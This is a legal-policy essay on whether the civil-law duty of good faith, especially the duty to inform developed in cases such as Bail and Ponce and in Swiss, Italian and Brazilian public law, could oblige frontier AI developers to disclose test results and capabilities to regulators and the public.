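# Good faith as a legal standard for how AI developers treat regulators and the public

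## What is good faith in law, and why ask it of AI developers?

Good faith is a legal standard of honest and considerate dealing. It descends from the Roman *bona fides*, which governed everyday contracts such as sale. According to *Good Faith* (Ranieri, 2012), *bona fides* required a debtor to deliver what he had promised, do whatever else the purpose of the contract required, and refrain from anything that would defeat that purpose. Most civil codes in continental Europe, and many in Latin America, still contain some version of the duty.

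Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things that other people need to know and cannot easily find out, such as what a model can do, what went wrong in testing, and how close an accident came to happening. A duty of good faith might oblige them to volunteer such facts to regulators and, in some form, to the public. The case for this duty rests mostly on existing law, but courts shaped the doctrine with sellers, landlords and insurers in mind. Applying it to AI developers takes several steps, some of them weak.

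### Codes, precedents and general clauses

Lawyers sort most of the world's legal systems into two families. In civil-law countries, such as Germany, France and Brazil, the legislature sets out private law in a code, which judges apply to cases. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, much of private law grew out of court decisions, which bind later courts as precedents. Both families have statutes and influential judges, so the contrast is one of degree. Fuchs and Jackson, comparing English and German law in *Good Faith*, observe that good faith is often named as a key difference between the two families.

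English law recognises no general duty of good faith between the parties to a contract. The legal scholar Roy Goode, quoted by Ranieri, argues that business needs predictable outcomes enough to justify an occasional hard result. American law falls between the English and civil-law positions. But *Good Faith in Civil Law Systems* (Mackaay, 2011) cites a comparison of 14 European legal systems that found no systematic difference between civil-law and common-law systems in how good-faith problems are resolved. English judges often reach similar results through narrower doctrines, such as estoppel, which holds people to a position they have led others to rely on.

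In a civil code, the duty of good faith is usually a general clause, a broadly worded rule that courts fill in case by case. Article 2 of the Swiss Civil Code (in the version at droit-bilingue.ch), for example, requires everyone to act in good faith when exercising rights and performing obligations, and denies legal protection to the manifest abuse of a right. Unlike a speed limit, a general clause does not fix in advance what counts as a breach or what follows from one, which is why lawyers call it an "open norm", as Hesselink (2010) reports in *The Concept of Good Faith*. Judges work out what it requires in each dispute, scholars sort the decisions into types of case, and over decades a body of fairly specific duties builds up. Legislatures sometimes write one of these duties into the code. After the First World War, German courts used their clause to adjust contracts that drastic changes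 had upset, and in 2002 the legislature codified that practice.

Hesselink concludes from this history that judges who apply good faith are making new rules while appearing to apply an old one. If he is right, a company bound by a general clause will learn some of its duties only when a court announces them. Anyone who wants to extend the clause to AI has to address this drawback.

### An honest mind and honest conduct

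The phrase has two meanings, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Subjective good faith is an honest state of mind, such as that of someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle from an ordinary bicycle shop. Many legal codes give such a buyer some protection. According to Mackaay, a common solution is that the owner gets the goods back but the buyer recovers the price, provided the buyer bought them from a dealer in similar goods or at an open market. Ignorance alone is not enough. Mackaay reads the rules as a test of whether the buyer took adequate precautions, and more is at stake when the object is expensive or the seller is suspicious. Someone who buys a bicycle in a car park at night for a tenth of the usual price will have trouble claiming to have been deceived.

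Objective good faith is a standard of conduct, and an outsider can judge whether someone met it. For example, a man is selling a house whose cellar floods every spring. The buyer visits in August, when the cellar is dry, and the seller doesn't mention the flooding. The seller has told no lie and may think he is honest. But he knows the decisive fact, the buyer has no reasonable way to discover it, and the price depends on the buyer not discovering it. His silence falls short of the standard whatever he privately believed. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, an academic model code for European private law that Mackaay quotes, defines this kind of good faith by "honesty, openness and consideration" for the other side's interests.

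German has separate terms for the subjective state of mind (*guter Glaube*) and the objective standard of conduct (*Treu und Glauben*). French uses *bonne foi* for both, and Ranieri notes that English lawyers tend to understand good faith only as a state of mind. Even within corporate law, the form required can vary. In *Good Faith in Corporate Law*, Licht (2025) argues that relationships of trust between unequal parties call for the subjective form, bargains between equals call for the objective one, and controlling shareholders need some of each.

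The difference between subjective and objective good faith matters for AI developers because a company may sincerely believe its new model is harmless while withholding a test result that would lead a regulator to disagree. That company has subjective good faith but not objective good faith. A duty that required only sincerity would allow this, so the objective duty is worth examining here.

### What the regulator cannot see

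*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an inherent information deficit between industry and government. Its example is the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models that now dominate the field.

The deficit has continued since those drafts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on publicly available documents and products. Readers of those documents can rarely tell under what conditions the company ran a test, whether the result holds more widely, or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. Developers sometimes grant deeper access, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

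Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company. They propose a profession of independent auditors, which is a good but partial remedy. If outsiders can't yet rule out deception, oversight depends partly on the developer's honesty, which gives lawmakers a reason to require that honesty directly.

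Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to observe. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research, with little outside oversight. Some new rules, including California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, call for periodic private reports that could cover such use, but what those reports should contain is much less settled. The public does not receive them, so it is in a worse position than the regulator. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) called the public's view into company practices inadequate and thought that scientists and policymakers had a view little better.

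Detailed rules also have a second weakness: they become outdated. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. Statutes change more slowly. In a 2024 opinion on Brazil's AI bill, the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB) warned that regulation in this area can quickly become obsolete and recommended anchoring it in general principles. A general clause is attractive here because it contains no list of tests or thresholds to go out of date.

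The third difficulty is that even if the rules were current, a company could follow the letter of a rule and still hide what matters. Economists call the wider pattern opportunism, and Mackaay defines objective good faith as its exact opposite. He draws on the legal scholar Timothy Muris, who described opportunism as acting against the other side's understanding of the deal without necessarily breaching any explicit term.

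Suppose a law requires developers to report the results of every test named in their published safety plans. A company also runs a test that its plan does not name and learns that its model can break into a well-defended corporate network unaided. It reports the results of every named test and omits this one. The company has arguably complied, but the regulator may be worse off than with no report at all, because the report looks complete. The legislature can require companies to report that test next year, but the company will know about the next gap before anyone else does.

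Mackaay thinks good faith exists for this kind of situation. He treats it as a residual concept, which courts should use sparingly when no specific rule applies. He argues that the damage spreads because people who fear opportunism spend money guarding against it or stop dealing altogether. By analogy, a regulator that cannot trust what companies submit will demand more documents and inspections from all of them, including the candid ones. However, Mackaay's argument is about partners who expect to share the gains of a joint venture, and it is debatable whether a company and its regulator are partners in anything like that sense.

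### Two relationships without a contract

A developer and its regulator deal with each other because a statute requires it. They exchange nothing, and the regulator can punish the developer based on what it discloses. A developer that reveals a dangerous capability may lose the right to release its product, whereas a seller who reveals a damp cellar loses only part of the price. In the United States, the terms are also unclear in advance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A cautious company lawyer will see these as reasons to say as little as possible.

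The developer's relationship with the public is looser. Some members of the public are customers who have a contract of sorts with the company because they accepted its terms of service, but many others have agreed to nothing. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the company that trained it. They could not have bargained for information or asked questions beforehand, and most of them did not rely on any particular statement by the company.

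Good faith is most firmly established in contract law because a contract gives judges what they need to apply it, namely two identifiable parties and a common purpose that shows when silence is unfair. Outside contract the doctrine is weaker, to a degree that varies by country. When Ranieri surveyed the field, France's highest civil court accepted it only for contractual relations. Germany has gone much further. *History of the Good Faith Principle in Germany from 1900 till 1945* (Nam, 2018) describes it as fundamental today even where one side holds public power over the other. Extending good faith from contract to regulation therefore has precedent in at least one major legal system, but extending it to a duty owed to the public at large would be a larger step.

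### Who has proposed it

The nearest proposal is the philosopher Benjamin Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026). It starts from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who hold discretionary power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and that users cannot check those decisions but come to rely on them over months. In his view, a developer that designs a product to present itself as acting for the user has in effect undertaken to act for the user. Lange derives four duties from this: loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

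Two of Lange's duties, good faith and candour, have names that match the present subject, but they are narrower in content. Good faith limits the purposes for which a company may revise an assistant that people have come to depend on, and candour requires it to tell them about material changes. The company owes both duties to individual users. Lange mentions regulators mainly as possible later readers of the company's internal records, and does not cover the hospital's patients. He also addresses how a company should organise itself, and offers no legal remedy. He has reason to keep the claim small, because critics of earlier and broader attempts to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries objected that the label might crowd out stronger measures. A vague duty of good faith would invite the same objection.

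A Brazilian AI bill explicitly requires good faith. Article 3 of the original text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), requires the development, implementation and use of AI systems to observe good faith, along with a list of principles. The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March, according to the official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). FIEMG (2025), an industry federation, read the Senate's version as still resting on ideals of good faith. The bill is not law. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that the Chamber was debating it in October 2026 together with 37 attached proposals. The original provision is also very general, since it covers AI of every kind and does not identify anyone to whom a developer owes the duty.

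Other proposals instead spell out particular obligations. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* would require large developers to write and publish a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. The size threshold might be around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. ARI wants minimum federal standards for such plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating the large developer as an entity, instead of its models or their uses. That fits well with good faith, which also concerns how a person or company behaves, but the argument is about whom to regulate and leaves open what standard of conduct to require.

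Nobody seems to have published a full proposal in English or Portuguese for a duty of good faith owed by frontier developers to regulators and the public. One may exist in German, French, Italian or Spanish legal writing, where it would most naturally arise. Until one is found, anyone arguing for such a duty has to build the argument from existing law.

Such a duty would need specific content. "Be honest and considerate" is enough for a general clause, but not for an engineer deciding whether she must report a surprising test result to the authorities. The duty would also have to be owed to someone in particular, because nobody may be entitled to enforce a duty owed to everyone. It would need a test for breach, which is hardest to apply to a company that did not know because it did not look. The bicycle buyer's position suggests that ignorance excuses only those who took proper precautions,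 and Lange reaches much the same result for developers through his duty of care. The duty would also need a sanction. In a contract dispute, a court can award damages or refuse to enforce a term. When a company has withheld information from a regulator and nobody has yet been harmed, there is no contract term to strike out and no loss to compensate, so the penalty has to come from outside contract law.

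## What does good faith require in civil-law systems?

The civil codes of Germany, France, Italy and Quebec state the duty of good faith in a few short sentences, and courts have supplied most of its content. Courts have used it to add obligations that the parties never wrote down, to hold people liable for their conduct before a contract existed, and to stop people from abusing their rights. For AI developers, the most important added obligation is the duty to inform, which requires a party to volunteer information that the other side needs and cannot reasonably get.

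### Obligations nobody wrote down

Section 242 of the German Civil Code, in an English extract from the University of Konstanz, requires a debtor to perform in good faith. Read literally, it covers only the manner of performance. For example, a supplier should not deliver coal at three in the morning. German courts have long read it as binding both parties in all their dealings. In 2002 the legislature codified part of this case law in section 241(2), under which an obligation can require each party to take account of the other's rights and interests.

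German lawyers call the duties that good faith creates "side duties." A painter's main duty is to paint the room, but he must also avoid ruining the carpet, and if he finds rot behind a skirting board he may have to tell the customer. Many disclosure cases involve used cars. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held for decades that a seller who knows about accident damage must tell the buyer, even if the buyer doesn't ask, unless the damage was trivial.

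Italy's Civil Code sets out the duty in several articles. Article 1175 requires debtors and creditors to treat each other fairly, and Article 1375 requires the parties to perform a contract in good faith. The spa town of Fiuggi invoked the duty against a company that leased its mineral springs. The rent was linked to the price at which the company sold its bottled water, and for years the company kept that price low while selling to distributors in its own corporate group. The lease let the company set its prices, but in 1994 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, held that good faith limited this freedom and that the company could not use it simply to hold down the rent it owed the town.

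By the same reasoning, a developer that followed the exact wording of a reporting rule in order to hide an alarming test result would breach the duty of good faith, if that duty applies between a company and its regulator at all.

### Liability before a contract exists

A customer in a German department store asked to see some linoleum. An employee moved two rolls aside, and they fell on the customer and her child. She had not yet agreed to buy any linoleum, so she had no contract for it to sue on. Under ordinary accident law, the store could escape liability by showing that it had chosen and supervised the employee carefully. In 1911 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held the store liable anyway. The court reasoned that when the customer asked to see the goods and the store agreed to show them, they entered a relationship similar to a contract, which carried a duty of care.

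Lawyers call this *culpa in contrahendo*, or fault in the making of a contract. Section 311(2) of the German code now provides for it. As translated in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations* (2021), the duties in section 241(2) arise when negotiations begin, or when someone with a possible contract in mind gives the other side the opportunity to affect his rights or interests.

In 1976 the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to a fourteen-year-old girl who slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket while her mother was at the checkout. The girl did not intend to buy anything, but the court let her rely on the relationship between the shop and her mother. Someone who had only come in to get out of the rain would probably have had no such claim. German law therefore applies the duty before a purchase is made and extends it to people close to the customer, but it still requires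 a possible purchase.

Article 1337 of the Italian Civil Code requires good faith in negotiations. In 2007 the Court of Cassation held that when a financial firm breaks its duties to inform a client before they sign a contract, the client can claim damages but the contract remains valid. Article 1112 of the French Civil Code (Ministry of Justice translation) lets people start and break off negotiations freely, as long as they act in good faith. A party at fault must compensate the other side, but not for the profit the other side expected from the contract.

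### The French duty to inform

Article 1104 of the French Civil Code requires good faith in the negotiation, formation and performance of every contract, and the parties cannot opt out of it. Article 1112-1 turns part of that duty into a specific rule. A party who knows something of decisive importance for the other's consent must disclose it if the other is legitimately unaware of it or relies on the first party to mention it. Information is "of decisive importance" if it has a direct and necessary link to the content of the contract or the capacity of the parties.

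According to French Business Law's *Article 1112-1 of the French Civil Code*, a person who complains that information was withheld must show that the other side owed it. The other side must then show that it provided the information. The parties can neither limit nor exclude the duty to inform.

The one express exception is that nobody has to disclose an estimate of value. In the classic case, which the French Court of Cassation decided in 2000, a woman sold some photographs by Édouard Baldus, a nineteenth-century photographer, for 1,000 francs each, and later sold the same buyer more at the same price. He knew that they were worth far more, but the court held that he did not have to tell her. Buyers could not profit from learning a market if they had to disclose every bargain they found.

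Deliberate silence about other decisive facts is more serious. The law firm Soulier (2017) explains that French law now treats it as fraud, just like a lie, and that the victim can ask a court to annul the contract. In 2018 the legislature clarified that keeping quiet about one's own estimate of value is not fraud.

Article 1112-1 exempts only judgments about value, so the exception does not cover a developer's estimate of how much its model would help an attacker, which is a judgment about danger. The larger obstacle is that the article protects someone who is deciding whether to enter a contract, so it could help a developer's customers but not a regulator or a bystander.

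### Hydro-Québec and the soil reports

A fuller judicial account of the duty to inform comes from a case in Quebec, which has a civil code although most of Canada follows the common law. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the case, *Banque de Montréal c. Bail Ltée*, in 1992. The dispute began with poor ground at a building site.

In May 1977 Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, invited bids to build a substation in the north-east of the province. It gave the bidders a soil report from 1974 that suggested fairly good conditions. It then commissioned more boreholes. On 30 June, after hearing the first results, it increased the planned covering on the access road from 18 inches to 54. Five days later it awarded the contract, at a fixed price, to the joint venture Bail/Sotrim, which subcontracted the earthworks to Laprise.

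Laprise ran into difficulty within weeks. In August, Hydro-Québec's soil consultants visited the site and recommended raising it by three feet. They warned that groundwater might still make some of the digging hard. Their full report, which arrived at the end of September, described worse ground than the 1974 report had and listed ways to deal with it. Hydro-Québec raised the site but did not pass on the August letter or the September report.

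In February 1978, Hydro-Québec's staff recorded at an internal meeting that it was impossible to move around the site and that the walls of ditches dug according to the plans would not hold. Two days later, the company told the contractors that it would not pay for extra drainage equipment. It eventually paid, but only after Bail/Sotrim waived its claims about the soil, apart from one existing dispute. Laprise gave Bail/Sotrim a similar waiver.

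The earthworks cost nearly five times what Laprise had bid, and in 1980 Laprise went bankrupt. The Bank of Montreal, which had taken over its claims, sued Bail/Sotrim over a contract amendment. In February 1983, someone anonymously sent Laprise a plan from the withheld report, and the bank sued Hydro-Québec too.

After 45 days of evidence, the trial judge found a "conspiracy of silence and deception". The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that Laprise had been digging in that soil for months and would have learned nothing from the report. The Supreme Court restored most of the trial judge's decision. Justice Charles Gonthier wrote that a builder's experience of a site is not equivalent to the knowledge of soil specialists who have drilled it and studied the samples. The information would also have changed the negotiations. The presidents of both firms had testified that they would have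 demanded a new contract, and the trial judge believed them.

Drawing on the French scholar Jacques Ghestin, Gonthier identified three elements that he thought were present wherever courts had found a duty to inform:

- **Knowledge:** the party with the duty knows the information, or a court will presume that it does.
- **Decisive importance:** the information matters decisively to the other side.
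- **Inability or reliance:** the other side cannot find the information out for itself, or legitimately relies on the first party to provide it.

The duty to inform covers presumed knowledge, so a company cannot always protect itself by failing to investigate. Gonthier's example was a manufacturer, whom the law presumes to know the dangers of its own product. A later Quebec case that the law firm Miller Thomson describes went further. The court held that the province's transport ministry had breached the duty simply by not carrying out a soil survey when it hired a contractor to repair some bridges.

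How much a party must disclose depends on the setting. For large construction projects, Gonthier considered who had agreed to bear the risk, which side had more expertise, and how much the contract changed during the work. Builders normally bear the risk of bad ground, so they should investigate the site. But the owner must not distort their assessment of the risk, by action or by silence. Here Hydro-Québec had taken some responsibility for the soil data and had access to specialists that the builders lacked. It had also changed the project so often that the builders were in effect repeatedly agreeing to a new contract, and they needed good information each time.

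### Why the subcontractor could recover

Laprise had no contract with Hydro-Québec, so the bank had to rely on the general rule that people must pay for harm they cause through their own fault. Gonthier refused to hold that breaking a contract is automatically a wrong against every outsider who suffers from it. In an outsider's claim, he reasoned, the contract is just one of the facts a court considers when it asks how a reasonable person in Hydro-Québec's position would have treated the outsider. But he thought that good faith in contracts and the general duty of good conduct come from the same source, so a party to a contract must show outsiders the same good faith it owes its partner.

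Two earlier cases illustrate this. In one, a court held that a contractor who had agreed with the province to maintain a road in winter could be liable to the people who used it, because the contract plainly benefited them. In the other, an alarm company had promised a customer that it would call the fire brigade if the alarm went off, but it failed to call, and the customer's insurer could not recover from the company. The promise was for the customer alone, and an ordinary citizen who learned of the alarm would have had no legal duty to call.

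Laprise's position was like that of the road users. Large projects normally involve subcontractors, the bidding documents provided for their use, and information about the soil is most useful to whoever has to dig. Hydro-Québec had to pay the difference between Laprise's costs and what Laprise had received, which was $6,438,674, plus interest. The court struck out a further $2 million for the destruction of the business because nobody had proved that figure. The claim was in time because the time limit ran only from the discovery in 1983. Until then, Hydro-Québec's silence had prevented Laprise from knowing it had a claim.

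This is the most encouraging part of the judgment for extending the duty to AI, but it has a limit. Gonthier accepted that a duty to inform can arise without a contract, but he declined to explore the point because Hydro-Québec's duties to Laprise depended largely on its contract with Bail/Sotrim. Laprise was not a party to that contract, but it was working on the project the contract covered.

### Abuse of rights and contradictory conduct

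Good faith also limits how people may use their legal rights. *Abuse of Rights*, an article on French and Quebec law, quotes a provision from the older codes that lets owners use their property "in the most absolute manner", as long as no law or regulation prohibits the use. A French landowner named Coquerel put up tall wooden frames topped with iron spikes, and the spikes tore one of his neighbour's airships. The frames had no use to him except to harm or pressure his neighbour. In 1915 the Court of Cassation upheld an award of damages and an order to remove the spikes. *Abuse of Right in Quebec* traces Quebec's abuse-of-right doctrine to French property law of this kind.

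Quebec has since written the doctrine into its code. In the National Assembly of Québec's English text, Article 6 requires people to exercise their civil rights in good faith. Article 7 prohibits them from exercising a right in order to injure someone or "in an excessive and unreasonable manner", so a person can abuse a right without malice.

In *Houle v. Banque Nationale du Canada* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada held a bank liable for the way it enforced a loan. Four brothers owned a company that owed the bank a great deal of money, and the bank knew they were about to sell their shares. The bank was entitled to call in the loan, but it then seized and sold the company's assets unreasonably soon, with no justification for the rush. It had to compensate the brothers for their loss, even though they were not parties to the loan. The bank could have enforced the loan lawfully by giving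 the company reasonable time.

The rule against contradicting one's own earlier conduct (*venire contra factum proprium*) protects someone who has relied on that conduct. In Germany, a contract to sell land is normally void unless a notary records it. In 1967 the Federal Court of Justice held that a merchant who had invoked his business reputation to persuade the other side to do without a notary could not then escape the deal because there had been no notary. He hadn't necessarily lied, because he may have meant to keep his word when he gave it. By analogy, a developer that had persuaded a regulator to accept a voluntary commitment in place of a formal condition might find it hard to argue later that the commitment had no legal force.

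### Room for self-interest

These duties don't require anyone to reveal everything or to put the other side first. In *Ponce v. Société d’investissements Rhéaume ltée* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished two levels of duty. Trustees and others who hold powers for someone else's benefit must put that person's interests ahead of their own. Parties to a contract have a lighter duty under Article 1375 of the Quebec code. They may pursue their own interests but must take the other side's into account.

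Antoine Ponce and Daniel Riopel violated even the lighter duty. They ran three insurance companies and had agreed with the majority shareholders to share in the profits. When they learned that a major company wanted to buy the group, they kept quiet, bought out the shareholders and resold the shares. They also had the buyer sign a confidentiality agreement that stopped it from approaching the shareholders directly. The trial judge found that when one shareholder asked Ponce whether the major company was interested, he said it was not.

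The two men argued that the company's interest was merely a sign of market value, which a buyer may keep to himself. The buyer in the Baldus case won with a similar argument. But Ponce and Riopel had done more than judge prices better. They knew of an actual buyer and had hidden this from people who had trusted them for years. The court found all three elements from *Bail* present. It added that disclosure would not have required the two men to sacrifice their own interests.

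The victim of a breach of good faith can normally recover its own loss, but not the wrongdoer's profits. Here, however, the concealment had made it impossible for the shareholders to prove what they would have earned. The court therefore presumed that the shareholders' loss equalled the $11,884,743 profit on the resale unless Ponce and Riopel could show otherwise, which they could not. Courts could use a similar presumption wherever a company's silence has destroyed the evidence of the harm it caused, but only if someone had suffered a loss.

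Hydro-Québec, which lost in 1992, won an equally important case about the limits of the duty. In 1969 it had agreed to buy power from a plant at Churchill Falls at low fixed prices for 40 years, with automatic renewal for another 25. Market prices later rose far above the contract price, and the plant's owner asked the courts to order a renegotiation. The Supreme Court of Canada refused in *Churchill Falls (Labrador) Corp. v. Hydro-Québec* (2018). In return for the low prices, Hydro-Québec had guaranteed to cover construction cost overruns and taken the risk that prices would fall. The law firm Fasken (2018) summarises the ruling as holding that insisting on the words of a contract breaches good faith only when it is unreasonable in the circumstances.

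In *Bail*, Gonthier warned that the duty to inform should not displace everyone's basic obligation to make their own enquiries. The bridge contractor in the Miller Thomson case had been careless too, and the court took that into account. It is hard to predict how much weight a court will give to such carelessness. Mondaq's *Vendors should you disclose all known facts* describes a developer that bought land in Quebec and then faced unexpected construction costs. The trial judge thought that an experienced buyer should have tested the soil, especially since the deed excluded any warranty about it. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Although the seller had answered the buyer's questions honestly, it should also have volunteered whatever was likely to influence the purchase.

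In that case, the seller knew that a particular buyer was about to commit money, and to what. Read alone, the ruling comes close to imposing a duty to disclose everything, but without such a relationship, a court would find it much harder to decide which facts were decisive, and for whom.

### How much discretion do judges have?

Critics have complained for about a century that general clauses give judges unlimited power. The German jurist Justus Wilhelm Hedemann gave the classic warning in a short 1933 book whose title translates as *The Flight into General Clauses*. He feared that judges who could always appeal to good faith would stop reasoning carefully, leaving the law uncertain and open to arbitrary decisions. Judges in Nazi Germany soon used general clauses to read the regime's ideology into a code whose text had barely changed, as the legal historian Bernd Rüthers documented in 1968.

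The usual reply is that settled groups of cases, such as those on contradictory conduct and abuse of rights, now limit how judges apply the clause, because a judge who wants to depart from one has to explain why. Quebec's duty to inform developed similarly. Courts first recognised it for particular relationships, such as those between manufacturers and users, doctors and patients, and banks and guarantors. *Bail* brought the common elements together in 1992, and the Supreme Court used the same elements in 2023.

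Lower courts also use them. The law firm Fasken (2023) describes a road project in which a ministry had reports showing that several local wells already failed drinking-water standards and that cutting through rock could increase the risk of contamination. The ministry did not give the reports to its contractor, and the Superior Court, relying on *Bail*, held that it should have. A lawyer who knew *Bail* could have advised the ministry to share them.

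This reply is good, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The German merchant who had talked the other side out of using a notary lost his case in 1967. Forty years earlier, the Reichsgericht had heard a very similar case, in which a nobleman promised an employee a house and assured him that a nobleman's word was enough. The nobleman won because the employee had known that the law required a notary. Scholars can distinguish the two decisions, but few people could have predicted both. The Quebec land case shows the same uncertainty, since the trial judge and the Court of Appeal disagreed about what the seller's duty covered. In *Bail*, by contrast, the courts disagreed mainly about the facts.

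Case groups make the law predictable where there are many cases. A Quebec builder or a German car dealer can find out fairly easily what good faith requires. No comparable group covers an AI developer that keeps quiet about what its model can do, so the first companies to face such a claim would have little more than analogies to go on. This uncertainty is tolerable if the consequence is compensation, but much less so if it is a fine, because constitutions limit how vague a penal rule can be. New groups also form slowly. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a manufacturer's duty to warn users in 1921 but did not state the general test until 1992.

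## Does good faith bind a company in its dealings with the state and with strangers?

Good faith in private law depends on a contractual link, which regulators and bystanders usually do not have with a frontier developer. But several countries have written good faith into their public law, and in Switzerland, Italy and Brazil the wording covers private parties as well as officials. Courts there mostly use the duty to take advantages away from people who were dishonest with the state. German courts made Volkswagen pay car buyers with whom it had no contract, because it had deceived a regulator, but they relied on a rule against intentional wrongdoing, which is much harder to prove than a breach of good faith.

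### Good faith as protection from the state

In the 1950s, a civil servant's widow in East Germany asked the authorities in West Berlin whether she would receive a pension if she moved there. They assured her she would. She moved, and they paid her until they noticed that she did not meet one of the legal conditions. In 1956 a Berlin court ruled in her favor because she had changed her whole life in reliance on an official promise.

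German lawyers call this the protection of legitimate expectations, the main form that good faith takes in German public law. Section 48 of the Administrative Procedure Act now sets out much of it. An authority that wants to withdraw an unlawful benefit must consider the recipient's reliance on it and may have to compensate them.

The duty here falls on the state. The recipient's honesty matters only because he loses protection if he obtained the benefit by deception or by giving materially wrong or incomplete information. By analogy, a developer that won an approval with a selective test report could hardly complain when the authority withdrew it. Withdrawal is a real consequence for a lack of candour, but it leaves the company no worse off than if it had never received the approval.

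### Switzerland: volunteering bad news

The Swiss constitution (Swiss Confederation, 1999) imposes a broader duty. Article 5(3) requires "state institutions and private persons" to act in good faith, and its German text uses the German Civil Code's phrase, *Treu und Glauben*. Article 9 separately entitles people to good faith from the state, so the reference to private persons in article 5(3) must add something beyond that entitlement.

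Swiss courts have often applied private parties' duty of good faith to court procedure. For example, a party that learns a judge may be biased has to object at once. If it holds back the objection until it has lost the case, it forfeits the right to object.

The cases on citizenship go further. A foreigner married to a Swiss citizen can apply for simplified naturalisation, but only if the marriage is stable both at the time of the application and when the authority decides. Officials cannot directly observe whether a marriage is stable. The Federal Supreme Court has held that an applicant who knows about this condition must tell the authority, without being asked, if the marriage breaks down in the meantime. The court based this duty on good faith together with a statutory duty to cooperate in the proceedings. If the couple separates soon after the decision, the authority may presume that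 the marriage was already failing. The new citizen then has to offer another plausible explanation or risk losing the citizenship.

This is probably the closest existing model for a good-faith duty of candour to the state. All three elements of the duty to inform in *Bail*, the Hydro-Québec case, are present. The presumption also deals with the problem of proof when only one side knows what happened.

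However, the power to annul a naturalisation comes from the citizenship statute, which covers the concealment of important facts, and Article 5(3) itself contains no penalty. The duty to disclose also depends on the applicant having asked the state for something. If a developer needed approval before releasing a model, the Swiss reasoning would apply well, and the developer would have to report any dangerous capability it discovered while the authority was still deciding. If the developer can release the model without approval, it is not an applicant and the argument is much weaker. No Swiss court appears to have considered either situation.

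### Italy: a duty in both directions

In 2020 the Italian parliament added paragraph 2-bis to article 1 of Law 241/1990, the country's general statute on administrative procedure. Under this paragraph, cooperation and good faith govern relations between citizens and the public administration. Lawyers disagree about how much this changed, because Italian courts already expected good faith from officials. Marletta (2022) argues in *I profili innovativi dell'introduzione legislativa dei principi di collaborazione e buona fede* that the provision is a real innovation.

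In 2021 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, described the duty of good faith as two-sided, binding everyone who takes part in an administrative procedure. The court was deciding when the administration must compensate someone who has relied on a favourable decision that later turns out to be unlawful. It used the private party's duty to limit compensation, because a person who knew that the decision was unlawful, or could easily have seen it, had no reliance worth protecting. The court did not give the state a claim against a citizen who had been less than candid.

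Article 10 of the taxpayers' statute, Law 212/2000, has applied similar wording to taxpayers and the tax authority since 2000. The specific consequences it sets out favour the taxpayer, who pays no penalty for following the authority's guidance or for breaking a rule whose meaning was objectively uncertain.

The most telling Italian decisions concern companies that complied with the letter of tax law purely to gain an advantage the law did not intend. A developer that reports every test the rules name but omits an alarming one they don't name poses a similar problem. In 2008 the Court of Cassation prohibited such tax arrangements, relying on article 53 of the constitution, which requires people to contribute according to their means, although it could have used the good-faith provision in article 10 of the taxpayers' statute. Parliament later added a detailed prohibition to that statute.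 The court's choice suggests that good faith is not a strong basis for obligations towards the state, since this was an obvious place to use it.

Uncooperative taxpayers do face one practical sanction, as those who fail to hand over documents after a formal request generally cannot use them later in their own favour. The Court of Cassation has linked this rule to loyalty and cooperation, but the rule comes from a separate tax provision and applies only once the authority has asked.

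### Brazil: duties to answer

Brazil, whose pending AI bill also names good faith, has the most detailed text of the three. Article 4 of Law 9,784/1999 requires people who deal with the federal administration to state the facts truthfully, behave with loyalty, courtesy and good faith, and avoid acting recklessly. They must also supply the information the administration requests and help clarify the facts.

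Because this part of article 4 refers to "requests", a company can satisfy it by answering questions accurately, and a regulator that doesn't know about a capability won't ask about it. The duties of loyalty and of helping to clarify the facts could support a wider reading, under which a company could not knowingly let an authority make a decision on a mistaken basis. But courts do not appear to have developed the article into a general duty to volunteer information.

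Article 4 also carries no penalty of its own, so the consequences come from elsewhere in the law. Under article 54, the administration normally has five years to annul an unlawful decision that benefits someone, but this limit does not protect a person who acted in proven bad faith. A company that hid a decisive fact to obtain a licence could therefore lose it even after five years.

In 2021, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice applied a more demanding test to public employees who had been overpaid because of an administrative error. They must return the money unless they can prove objective good faith, above all by showing that they could not have noticed the mistake. An employee who was sincerely unaware of the error because she never looked at her payslip would struggle to meet this test. The same reasoning could help address companies that avoid finding out what their models can do, although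 here too the court was deciding only whether someone could keep a benefit.

### France's right to make a mistake

France took a different approach in August 2018, when it enacted a law intended to put the state "at the service of a society of trust". Someone who breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a factual error in a declaration, escapes an administrative penalty if they correct the mistake on their own initiative or within the time the administration gives them. The press called this the "right to make a mistake".

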